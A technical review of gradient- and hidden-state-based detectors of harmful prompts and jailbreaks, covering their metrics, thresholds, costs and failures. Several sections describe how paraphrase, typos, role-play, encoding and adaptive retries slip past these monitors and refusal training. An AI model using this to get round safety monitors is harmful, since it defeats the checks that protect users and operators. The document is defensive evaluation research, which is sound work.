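# How well gradient-based and representation-based detectors of harmful inputs withstand paraphrase and attack

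## Detectors that look inside the model and how they are judged

Companies that offer large language models train them to refuse harmful requests, and many add a separate filter for harmful requests or answers. Most of these filters examine only the text, but some use what the model computes from it. A *gradient-based detector* scores a text from derivatives of the model's loss, such as their direction or size. A *representation-based detector* scores it from the model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer. Both kinds flag a text when its score is high enough. People who want harmful help can reword, misspell or disguise a request, so good results on ordinary test prompts do not show how well a detector will work in use.

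### Hidden states, loss and gradients

The model splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. For each token, a layer draws in information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the token's list. A token's list at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, the last token's hidden state roughly summarizes the whole prompt, and many detectors use only that one.

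At the top of the stack the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Loss* measures how badly those probabilities fit some particular continuation. For a prompt x and a continuation y₁ … y_T it is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}).

If the model gave a one-token continuation probability 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; at probability 0.01, it is about 4.6. The *gradient* is the list of derivatives of this loss, usually with one entry for each of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts). Each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training uses the gradient to change the parameters, but a detector computes it without changing them. GradSafe, for instance, compares the gradient that a prompt induces with gradients from known unsafe prompts. Gradients take more computation than hidden states, which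 the model computes anyway, because they need a second pass backwards through the network.

### Where the detector sits

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort guardrails, their word for outside checks of this sort, by whether they act before the prompt reaches the model, while the model processes it, or after the answer exists. Gradient and hidden-state detectors belong to the middle group because they have nothing to measure until the model has run. A detector can still give its verdict before the user sees any of the answer if it scores the prompt at its last token, or it can give one during the answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor that scores every token of the prompt and answer. The score is meant to rise on a harmful request, fall below the alert level if the model refuses, and rise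 again if the model later starts to help.

How quickly a flag takes effect depends partly on the software that serves the model. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software that runs a *probe* (a small classifier trained on hidden states while the language model stays fixed) either inline, where it can stop the request, or asynchronously, where it only observes and logs. On a server that processes many users' requests together, Khatri expects at least one more token to be sent before an inline stop takes effect.

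Refusal is behaviour that the model learned in training, such as replying "I can't help with that". A detector is a separate component with its own threshold, which an operator can change without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model produces the harmful content and the guardrail also lets it through. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) justify this second barrier on the grounds that current refusal training is not robust enough alone.

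A text classifier is also a separate component, but it uses only the text. A common example is Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and answers into hazard categories. A text classifier works alongside any model, including one the operator can reach only through a company's interface, whereas an internal detector needs access to the model's workings ("white-box" access). Neither type is consistently more accurate. Alfano and colleagues' internal monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a general language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text, at a small fraction of the cost.

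### Kinds of prompt, and kinds of change

A model with refusal training will usually decline a request that states a harmful aim, such as "How can I steal from a shop without getting caught?" A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. A *pseudo-malicious prompt* is a harmless request whose wording resembles a harmful one. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The shopkeeper uses much the same vocabulary as the thief, so a detector that has learned the vocabulary will flag the shopkeeper's harmless request as well as the thief's harmful one.

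Robustness tests alter prompts in several ways. A *paraphrase* changes the words and sentence structure but keeps the meaning, and it may change nearly every token. *Character-level disguise* introduces typing errors, swaps letters, removes spaces or adds odd capitals. A human reader still sees the same words in the same order, but the model may receive different tokens, because a misspelt word often splits into different fragments.

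A typo can change a model's answer even when the request still means the same thing to a human reader. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) therefore distinguishes between preserving intent and preserving behaviour. An edit preserves intent if a human reader would take both versions as the same request, and it preserves behaviour if the model responds to both in the same way. An automated judge found intent intact in 94.6% of the paper's pairs of clean and altered prompts. Behaviour was less stable, and one malicious example with a typo in every second word got past the model's refusal training, although nobody had designed the typos to do this.

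An *adversarial suffix* is text that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request to change the model's response. The wording of the request itself stays the same. An attack is *static* if the attacker prepared it without regard to the detector under test, and *adaptive* if the attacker designed or tuned it against that detector. An adaptive attack may use rewording, misspelling or a suffix, as long as the harmful goal stays the same.

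"Adaptive" describes how the attacker worked, which may not be clear from the finished text, so labels in the literature need some care. The final version of the test set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming" consists of prompts that a language model rewrote in a single attempt. They first tried a version with repeated feedback and found that it was not significantly better. A single rewrite without feedback from the detector is closer to a static attack.

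An altered prompt must also remain harmful, because otherwise the detector is right to let it pass. Kramár and colleagues automatically check that the model's answer to the rewritten prompt is harmful.

### Thresholds and error rates

A detector flags an input x if its score s(x) is at least a *threshold* τ. The *true positive rate* (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Reducing τ can raise both rates but never lowers either, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. Evaluations usually fix the FPR first. For example, "TPR at 1% FPR" is the share of harmful inputs flagged when the threshold is set so that 1% of harmless inputs are flagged.

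Researchers set their detectors' thresholds at quite different levels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrate classifiers at Anthropic to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Zhang and colleagues allow a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% and set each threshold on 200 ordinary prompts, so each threshold depends on about ten of them. When they ran four existing detectors on new prompts, the actual FPR ranged from 3% to 9%.

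The FPR also depends on which harmless prompts are tested. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, with thresholds set for an FPR of about 5% on ordinary prompts, GradSafe flagged 9% of harmless prompts that look malicious, and HSF, a hidden-state classifier, flagged 32%. The problem also affects detectors that don't look inside the model, as SelfDefend, which has a language model judge the text, flagged 55%. One hidden-state method flagged only 3%. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports the same gap for refusals. Two defences kept average refusals under 1% on ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, but raised them by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones. How much weight to give these false alarms is a judgement. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on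 a harmless security question that looks like an attack.

Plotting TPR against FPR at every threshold gives the ROC curve, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, describes AUROC as the probability that a random positive example (here a harmful input) scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

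### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 90 of the harmful prompts and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. So 90 of the 10,089 flagged prompts, or 0.9%, are harmful.

The share of flags that are correct is the *precision*. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it for any share π of harmful inputs as

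precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

With the same TPR and FPR throughout, precision runs from nearly perfect to nearly nil:

| Harmful share of 1,000,000 prompts | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) arrives at the two middle precisions for a hypothetical defence with these same error rates.

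*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same point about computer security. It imagined a site with a million log records a day, of which twenty came from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits how well such a system can perform. The same is true of the prompt example. Raising the TPR from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% instead increases it to 47%.

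AUROC does not reflect this, because it does not depend on how common harmful inputs are. It also averages over every threshold, including many that no operator would use. The part of the curve below 1% FPR can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector with 90% TPR at 1% FPR can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.891 to 0.999, and even at 0.999, more than 99% of its flags can be wrong if harmful inputs are rare enough.

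Abbasi and colleagues found that a detector that examines records of AI agents' actions, with an AUROC of 0.879, had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions contained an attack, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, far more than they would expect in real use. Google recommends AUROC for comparing models when the data are roughly balanced, and Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare (*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, 2015).

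A detector with low precision can still be useful, because a flagged input can go to a second check instead of being refused. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a month of live traffic, a probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a slower, more accurate classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. Many false alarms from the first stage are acceptable if the second stage needs little enough compute to run on every exchange the first one flags.

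Attacks require two further measures. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks that obtain the harmful behaviour, and it can differ greatly depending on whether the detector is on. The *joint evasion rate* is the share that both obtain harmful help and go unflagged. Zhang and colleagues calculate it as ASR × (1 − TPR), which is exact only if success and detection are independent. Suppose 60 of 100 attacks work and the detector flags 50 of the 100. The formula gives 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how many of the 60 successful attacks the detector flagged.

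### What "robust" means

A detector's robustness depends on the changes allowed to the input and on the operating threshold. Let A(x) be the set of versions of a harmful prompt x that a test allows, all of them still harmful. At threshold τ, the detector's worst-case TPR is the share of harmful prompts for which the score s(x′) is at least τ for every x′ in A(x). Its average-case TPR is the share it flags when x′ is drawn at random from A(x). Either figure should be reported with the FPR at the same τ, because a detector that flags everything gets a perfect TPR on both measures but is useless. The harmless prompts used to measure FPR should include some with typos and odd phrasing, because ordinary users write such prompts.

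How robust a probe appears can depend heavily on the metric and the false-positive rate chosen. David and colleagues trained a probe on clean text and then added about three common typing slips to each message. AUROC barely changed, falling from 0.998 to 0.993. TPR fell from 99.5% to 96.7% at 5% FPR, and from 97.4% to 85.4% at 1% FPR.

The gap between average and worst case matters most when someone is trying to evade the detector. If a detector catches 99% of the allowed rewordings of a request, a user who happens to write one of them will almost certainly trigger it. Someone who can try a hundred rewordings, with no consequence for failing, has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it if the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. Tests with random typos or stock paraphrases estimate only the average case.

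## Detection from gradients

A safety-trained model is unlikely to answer a harmful request with "Sure". The gradient of the loss on that reply shows how each parameter would have to change to make the reply more likely. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, conjectured that for harmful requests these changes work against the safety training, and so are similar from one request to the next. The gradient for a harmless request should look different. Their detector, also called GradSafe, is based on this conjecture and is the baseline that most later gradient-based detectors are meant to beat.

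### How GradSafe scores a prompt

Xie and colleagues' setup needs only four reference prompts: two harmless ones (requests for a cake recipe and a story about pets) and two unsafe ones (a request for fake news and a role-play jailbreak). They pair each prompt with the reply "Sure", compute the loss on that reply, and take its gradient with respect to the parameters of Llama-2 7B, an open chat model from 2023.

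The result is billions of derivatives per prompt, most of which probably have little to do with safety. Since the parameters sit in matrices, the derivatives do too, and GradSafe cuts each matrix into its rows and, separately, into its columns. Llama-2 7B yields 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, or 2,498,560 slices in all. To compare two slices a and b, GradSafe uses their cosine similarity,

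cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The similarity is 1 if the slices point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For each slice, GradSafe averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get an unsafe reference. It then measures how similar each of the four prompts' gradients is to that reference, and subtracts the safe prompts' mean similarity from the unsafe prompts' mean. It keeps the slice if the gap is more than 1. For example, if the unsafe prompts have a mean similarity of 0.85 and the safe prompts −0.20, the gap is 1.05 and GradSafe keeps the slice. If the means are 0.95 and 0.10, the gap is only 0.85 and GradSafe drops the slice, even though the unsafe prompts' gradients are more similar to the reference.

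No cosine exceeds 1, so a gap above 1 is possible only if the safe prompts' mean is negative. In the slices that pass, the gradients of the cake and pet prompts therefore point roughly opposite to those of the unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts' mean similarity is a weaker test than it looks, because each unsafe prompt supplies half of the reference that GradSafe compares it with. Even two unsafe slices of equal length at right angles would each have a similarity of 0.71 to their average. In Llama-2 7B, 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns pass, about 200,000 slices in total.

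To judge a new prompt x, GradSafe pairs it with "Sure", computes the gradient and averages the similarities over the set K of surviving slices:

S(x) = (1/|K|) Σ cos(g_k(x), r_k), summed over k in K.

Here g_k(x) is slice k of the new prompt's gradient and r_k is the unsafe reference for that slice. GradSafe flags the prompt if S(x) is above 0.25.

### The original results

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot, and on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts resemble its 200 unsafe ones. Their main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Scoring prompts at random would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of harmful prompts, which is about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.44 on XSTest.

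GradSafe reached an AUPRC of 0.755 on ToxicChat and 0.936 on XSTest. Llama Guard, which started from the same base model but needed fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples, reached 0.635 and 0.889. At the 0.25 threshold, GradSafe caught 67% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat with a precision of 75%, and 95% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest with a precision of 86%. When Xie and colleagues replaced the plain average with a classifier trained on ToxicChat's training prompts, the AUPRC on ToxicChat rose to 0.816.

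These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one 2023 model and cover few kinds of attack. XSTest's unsafe prompts are short, and their aim is explicit. ToxicChat contains some jailbreaks, but Xie and colleagues used "jailbreak" and "unsafe" interchangeably and gave no separate figure for jailbreaks. They did not test adversarial suffixes, encoded text, systematic paraphrases or attacks adapted to GradSafe.

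### Gradient Cuff and the size of a gradient

Cosine similarity ignores how large a gradient is. The gradients (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a similarity of 1, although the second is ten times as long. The gradients (3, 4) and (4, −3) have the same length but a similarity of 0. GradSafe uses only the gradient's direction, while Gradient Cuff, which appeared in the same year, uses only the size of the gradient of a different quantity.

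Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and comply on the next. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define a prompt's *refusal loss* as the probability that the model does not refuse it. (The name is confusing, since this is not the loss that training minimizes.) To estimate it, Gradient Cuff samples N answers, usually ten, and looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry":

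f(x) = 1 − (number of refusals) / N.

If the model refuses four times out of ten, f(x) is 0.6.

Hu and colleagues plotted f for slightly altered versions of each prompt and found that it changed more steeply around malicious prompts than around harmless ones. The steepness is the length, or *norm*, of the gradient of f with respect to the prompt's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. A possible explanation is that a successful jailbreak lies close to prompts the model would refuse, so a small change can bring the refusal back.

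A backward pass cannot compute this gradient, because a search for stock phrases gives a yes or a no and has no useful derivative. Gradient Cuff instead uses what *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) calls zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient from the function's values alone. It adds the same small random vector to every token's embedding, samples ten more answers and records the change in f. After doing this for P random vectors u₁ … u_P, also ten by default, it combines the changes:

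g(x) = Σ u_i · [f(x + μu_i) − f(x)] / μ, with μ = 0.02.

Suppose one push raises the number of refusals from four to nine, so that f falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The change divided by μ is −25, so that direction adds −25u_i to the estimate. The model would probably not refuse a request for a cake recipe before or after the push, so every term would be zero.

Gradient Cuff tests a prompt in two stages. It first rejects the prompt if f(x) is below 0.5, meaning the model refused more than half of the first ten samples. Otherwise, it estimates g(x) and rejects the prompt if the norm of that estimate is above a threshold. Hu and colleagues used harmless prompts to set the threshold so that the two stages together reject at most a chosen share of them, 5% in the main experiments.

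Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of static attack built from 100 harmful instructions, including adversarial suffixes, rewordings by another language model, encoded text and translations. With Gradient Cuff on, Llama-2 7B refused 88.3% of the attacks on average and 2.2% of harmless prompts. The figures for Vicuna-7B, a model fine-tuned on 70,000 shared chatbot conversations, were 74.3% and 3.4%. These rates include prompts that the detector let through but the model then refused. Without a detector, Vicuna refused 23.3% of the attacks.

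The second stage matters most for Vicuna, where the first stage alone gave a refusal rate of 29.6%, compared with 69.8% on Llama-2, which refuses more readily. Performance also varied a lot between attacks. Vicuna with Gradient Cuff refused all the encoded requests but only 49.2% of the prompts from AutoDAN, an automated search that produces readable text. Adaptive versions of three of the attacks weakened the detector most on Vicuna.

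An answer without a stock refusal phrase can still be harmless, so Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the answers. By that measure, the attack success rate on Vicuna was 46.4% with no detector and 13.0% with Gradient Cuff. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave 76.7% and 25.7%. The detector cuts successful attacks by roughly two thirds or more on either measure, but the phrase count makes the undefended model look much worse than it is.

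*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) turns the same idea into a search for embedding noise that makes the model refuse. Within a fixed budget, the search finds such noise reliably for jailbreaks and less often for harmless prompts.

### SafeQuant and Gradient-Controlled Decoding

*SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar et al., 2025) keeps GradSafe's reply "Sure" but discards the sign and exact size of each derivative. It computes gradients for the last five layers only. For each neuron, it marks the positions of the 200 derivatives with the largest absolute values, producing a map of where the gradient is large. A clustering step compresses the map by replacing groups of similar rows with typical ones. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then learns from labelled examples which maps belong to harmful prompts.

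On ToxicChat, SafeQuant had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85, against 0.71 for GradSafe. On XSTest it did worse, with 0.85 against 0.90. Its largest leads were on two collections of disguised requests, tested on Llama-3 8B:

| Detector | F1 on WildJailbreak | F1 on WordGame |
|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| SafeQuant, random derivatives | 0.84 | 0.65 |
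| SafeQuant, largest derivatives | 0.85 | 0.80 |

WildJailbreak's prompts use persuasion and storytelling, while WordGame's hide harmful words behind substitutes. The comparison favours SafeQuant, because Padakandla and colleagues trained it on 80% of each collection and tested it on the rest, whereas GradSafe had only a handful of reference prompts. The third row shows a variant of SafeQuant that uses 200 randomly chosen derivatives per neuron. It did almost as well as the full method on WildJailbreak, so the labelled examples probably account for most of SafeQuant's lead there. Choosing the largest derivatives did help on WordGame.

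Padakandla and colleagues also left one category of harm at a time out of the WordGame training data. Accuracy on the missing category ranged from 86% to 97%. This is good evidence that SafeQuant can handle a new harmful topic, but training and testing used the same form of disguise.

*Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) stays closer to GradSafe but uses two replies. Xie and colleagues had found that GradSafe also works with "I'm sorry" in place of "Sure". AUPRC on XSTest fell only from 0.936 to 0.914, compared with 0.687 for the uninformative reply "I". The newer detector computes one similarity score with "Sure" and another with "Sorry", from ten unsafe and ten safe reference prompts, and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. The system then writes the first word or two of a refusal and lets the model continue. This fixes how the answer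 to a flagged prompt begins but not how it continues, and it has no effect on harmful prompts that the detector misses.

Chiniya and colleagues report 52% fewer false positives than GradSafe, but that reduction occurred only on XSTest. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Test set | Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 32 of 250 | 10 of 200 |
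| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 15 of 250 | 18 of 200 |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 79 of 4,717 | 123 of 366 |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 129 of 4,717 | 100 of 366 |

On ToxicChat the new detector raised more false alarms and missed fewer harmful prompts. Adding a second condition cannot by itself create flags, so this change must come from something else, such as different reference prompts or thresholds. The paper's "FP%" is lower than the FPR because it divides false alarms by all prompts, including harmful ones. For GradSafe on XSTest, the FP% is 7.1% and the FPR is 12.8%.

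Chiniya and colleagues also give two accounts of how they chose the thresholds. In one place they describe tuning them on the twenty reference prompts, and in another picking the best points on the curves for ToxicChat and XSTest. If they used the test sets, the results are somewhat optimistic.

### The premises behind the scores

GradSafe and Gradient-Controlled Decoding both depend on the gradient for a new kind of harmful request pointing in a similar direction to the gradients of the reference prompts. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, question whether detectors should use the sign of the gradient. Their detector, GradCoo, starts from GradSafe's four reference prompts and the same Llama-2 model, but takes the absolute value of every derivative. Its AUPRC was higher than GradSafe's, at 0.789 on ToxicChat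 and 0.955 on XSTest. When they put the signs back, AUPRC on XSTest fell to 0.575.

That collapse is weak evidence against signed directions in general. GradCoo divides a prompt's similarity to the unsafe reference by the sum of its similarities to the unsafe and safe references. This ratio works properly when both similarities are positive, which absolute values guarantee but signed values don't. GradSafe keeps the signs but doesn't use such a ratio, and it reaches 0.936. GradCoo and SafeQuant both drop the signs and beat GradSafe on ToxicChat, which is better evidence for dropping them.

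The reference prompts must also be representative. When Xie and colleagues drew different pairs of unsafe prompts from a pool of ten, AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. With five unsafe prompts, the average was 0.928 and the standard deviation 0.022. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference. SafeQuant replaces the reference prompts with hundreds or thousands of labelled training prompts, which must be representative too. Gradient Cuff needs no harmful examples, but its threshold depends on the harmless prompts used to set it. Hu and colleagues removed toxic, incomplete and very short prompts from their set, so real traffic may trigger more false alarms than their tests suggest.

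All of these detectors also depend on the model's safety training to produce the signal they measure. On the version of Llama-2 without safety training, GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from random scores. Gradient Cuff would fail completely on a model that never refuses, because f would equal 1 everywhere and its gradient would be zero. But it can still detect attacks that the model rarely refuses on its own. Qwen2-7B refused only 3% of encoded harmful requests without Gradient Cuff and all of them with it.

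GradSafe may not work well even on a safety-trained model. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) rebuilt GradSafe's reference for Qwen2.5-7B, which is safety-trained, and found that it separated harmful from harmless conversations barely better than chance. The weakness does not extend to every Qwen model and every kind of input, since Gradient-Controlled Decoding had an F1 score of 0.89 on XSTest's single prompts with Qwen3-8B. An operator would have to test the detector on the model it is meant to protect.

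### Computing cost and access

Wang and colleagues measure a guardrail's overhead by the response time and peak GPU memory it adds. GradSafe needs only one backward pass per prompt, as Sheta and colleagues note, but that pass takes a lot of memory. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a full gradient takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per entry, and the backward pass also has to store intermediate results. Gradient Cuff needs no backward pass, but with its default settings it samples up to 110 answers for each prompt.

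Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on Llama-3 8B in *SelfGrader*. GradSafe took 3.23 seconds and about 50.6 GB of extra memory, while Gradient Cuff took 39.76 seconds and about 1.8 GB. GradSafe let 62.85% of their static attacks pass, and Gradient Cuff let 7.67% pass. Zhang, Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival to both detectors, so they may not have tuned either one well, but they had no obvious reason to favour Gradient Cuff over GradSafe.

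Hu and colleagues' own measurements are quite different. On Vicuna-7B, Gradient Cuff raised response time from 0.41 to 4.59 seconds and memory use from 26 GB to 42 GB. They sampled many answers in parallel, which saves time but uses more memory, and this may explain much of the difference. Prompts rejected at the first stage need only ten samples and took about a second on Llama-2. Most harmless prompts pass that stage, so ordinary users would experience nearly the full delay.

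Chiniya and colleagues report that Gradient-Controlled Decoding delays the first token by only 13 to 18 milliseconds. That seems low because the undefended models took 80 to 101 milliseconds to produce their first token, and the method needs gradients for two replies. A backward pass normally takes more computation than the forward pass before it. Padakandla and colleagues don't report a similarly short delay for SafeQuant, and expect it to take longer than GradSafe because it uses gradients from five layers and a clustering step.

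The memory problem gets worse when the model runs on encrypted text so that the server cannot read the user's prompt. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that GradSafe needs about 110 GiB of extra memory in this setting, while JBShield, a detector that uses hidden states, needs about 5 GiB. Neither detector delayed the answer, because each ran on a second GPU while the model was writing.

GradSafe, SafeQuant and Gradient-Controlled Decoding need the model's weights and a way to run backward passes, so Xie and colleagues could not try GradSafe on GPT-4. Gradient Cuff has to alter the embeddings, which a company's public interface does not normally allow. The developer of a closed model could run any of the four, but an outside customer could run them only on a separate open model. The signal would then reflect the open model's safety training instead of the closed model's.

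## Detection from hidden states

A hidden-state detector applies a rule, often a weighted sum, to activations the model has already computed. Choosing this rule is easier than choosing the training examples, the layer and the tokens to score.

### The linear probe

A *linear probe* multiplies each entry of a hidden state h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b:

s(h) = w·h + b.

Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, and training had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A request with hidden state (3, 1) scores 2×3 − 1 − 1 = 4, and a request with hidden state (1, 2) scores 2×1 − 2 − 1 = −1. With a threshold of 0, the probe flags only the first request. The points that score 0 form a straight line, and the probe flags everything on one side of it. With 4,096 entries, the arithmetic is the same, but the boundary is a flat surface instead of a line.

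The weights come from labelled examples. Training converts each score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−s), so 4 becomes 0.98 and −1 becomes 0.27. It then adjusts w and b until p is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on the full training set 1,000 times and saw little or no overfitting.

A linear probe's score depends only on a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, so a change that leaves this sum the same doesn't affect the score. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries, the probe measures one direction, and changes along the 4,095 directions at right angles to it have no effect. Training guarantees only that the measured direction separates the training examples, so if the harmful ones happen to be ruder or longer, the probe may be measuring rudeness or length.

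### Refusal words and concept directions

A detector can take its direction from the model's own vocabulary instead of fitting weights. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that accept images as well as text. A model multiplies its final layer's hidden state by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying an earlier layer's hidden state by W shows roughly which words already score highly at that layer.

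Jiang and colleagues gave the model harmful image-and-text prompts and collected the words that were common in its refusals. They then added related words that ranked in the top five at some layer. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". The refusal vector r has a 1 for each listed token and a 0 for every other token. At each layer l, HiddenDetect computes

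F_l = cos(W h_l, r),

where h_l is the last token's hidden state. Six safe and six unsafe prompts determine which layers count. Jiang and colleagues averaged F_l over each group and looked at the gap between the two averages. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where the gap was wider than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open vision-language model, that range is layers 16 to 29. A prompt's score is the area under the curve of F_l across the range.

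On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC averaged 0.922 over four test sets, against 0.798 for GradSafe. The choice of layers mattered greatly. On a set of jailbreaks written out as images, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 (no better than chance) without the chosen layers. However, some of the six unsafe prompts have the same format as attacks in the test sets, so the layer choice may suit those attacks better than new ones.

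HiddenDetect measures one quantity, while JBShield measures two. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *JBShield* that a jailbreak contains a "toxic concept", which it shares with plain harmful requests, and a "jailbreak concept", which makes the model comply. They represent each concept by a direction in the hidden states, and JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores high on both.

To find the toxic direction, they pair harmful prompts with harmless ones at random and subtract one last-token hidden state from the other. A singular value decomposition then finds the single direction that accounts for most of these differences. The jailbreak direction comes from the same procedure with jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. Each concept has its own layer, the one where the two groups' hidden states are least similar on average. For a new prompt with hidden state e, the two scores are

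s_toxic = cos(e − mean harmless state, toxic direction)

s_jailbreak = cos(e − mean harmful state, jailbreak direction).

Each threshold maximizes the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate on the calibration prompts. A plain harmful request should pass the first test and fail the second, so JBShield is designed to leave it to the model's refusal training. A harmless role-play might pass the second test but should fail the first.

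With 30 calibration prompts of each kind, JBShield had an average F1 score of 0.94 over nine attacks and five models. The calibration jailbreaks came from the same nine attack methods as the test jailbreaks, so this score does not measure how well JBShield detects jailbreaks from a new method. The F1 score also varied with the number of calibration prompts. For PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, the score on Mistral-7B was 0.18 with ten prompts of each kind, 0.86 with thirty and 0.80 with fifty.

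Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also multiplied their directions by the vocabulary matrix to see which words scored highly. For several attacks, the jailbreak direction gave high scores to "sure" or "yes", which fits the idea that it represents a concept that produces compliance. But the high-scoring words were "character" and "persona" for a role-play attack, and "decode" for requests in Base64 (a standard text encoding). In those cases the direction seems to represent the attack's format at least as much as any general tendency to comply.

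### Trained classifiers and safe regions

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HSF*, use a more conventional classifier. They join the final layer's hidden states for the last k tokens of the prompt into one vector and train the classifier to give it a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. HSF blocks prompts that score above 0.5. They call the classifier a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, but the formula they give is a weighted sum followed by the logistic function, which makes it a linear probe on several tokens.

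The training set had 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless queries. For Mistral-7B, whose safety training is weaker, 750 queries from each group were also put into jailbreak templates. Results on Llama-2 7B depended heavily on k for the attacks DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fiction, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task.

| Tokens used (k) | DeepInception ASR with HSF on | ReNeLLM ASR with HSF on | AUROC on non-attack data |
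|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 21% | 0.9998 |
| 6 | 60% | 29% | 0.9997 |
| 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.9999 |
| 8 | 66% | 31% | 0.9997 |

Qian and colleagues' headline results for Llama-2 use k = 7. If they chose that value after seeing these results, the headline figures are too optimistic. AUROC was almost perfect at every k, so it did not reveal that the choice mattered. The attack figures are also inconsistent. DeepInception succeeded 44% of the time with no defence, but 60% or 66% of the time with the filter. A filter that only blocks prompts cannot raise an attack's success rate, so the two measurements must have differed in some other way.

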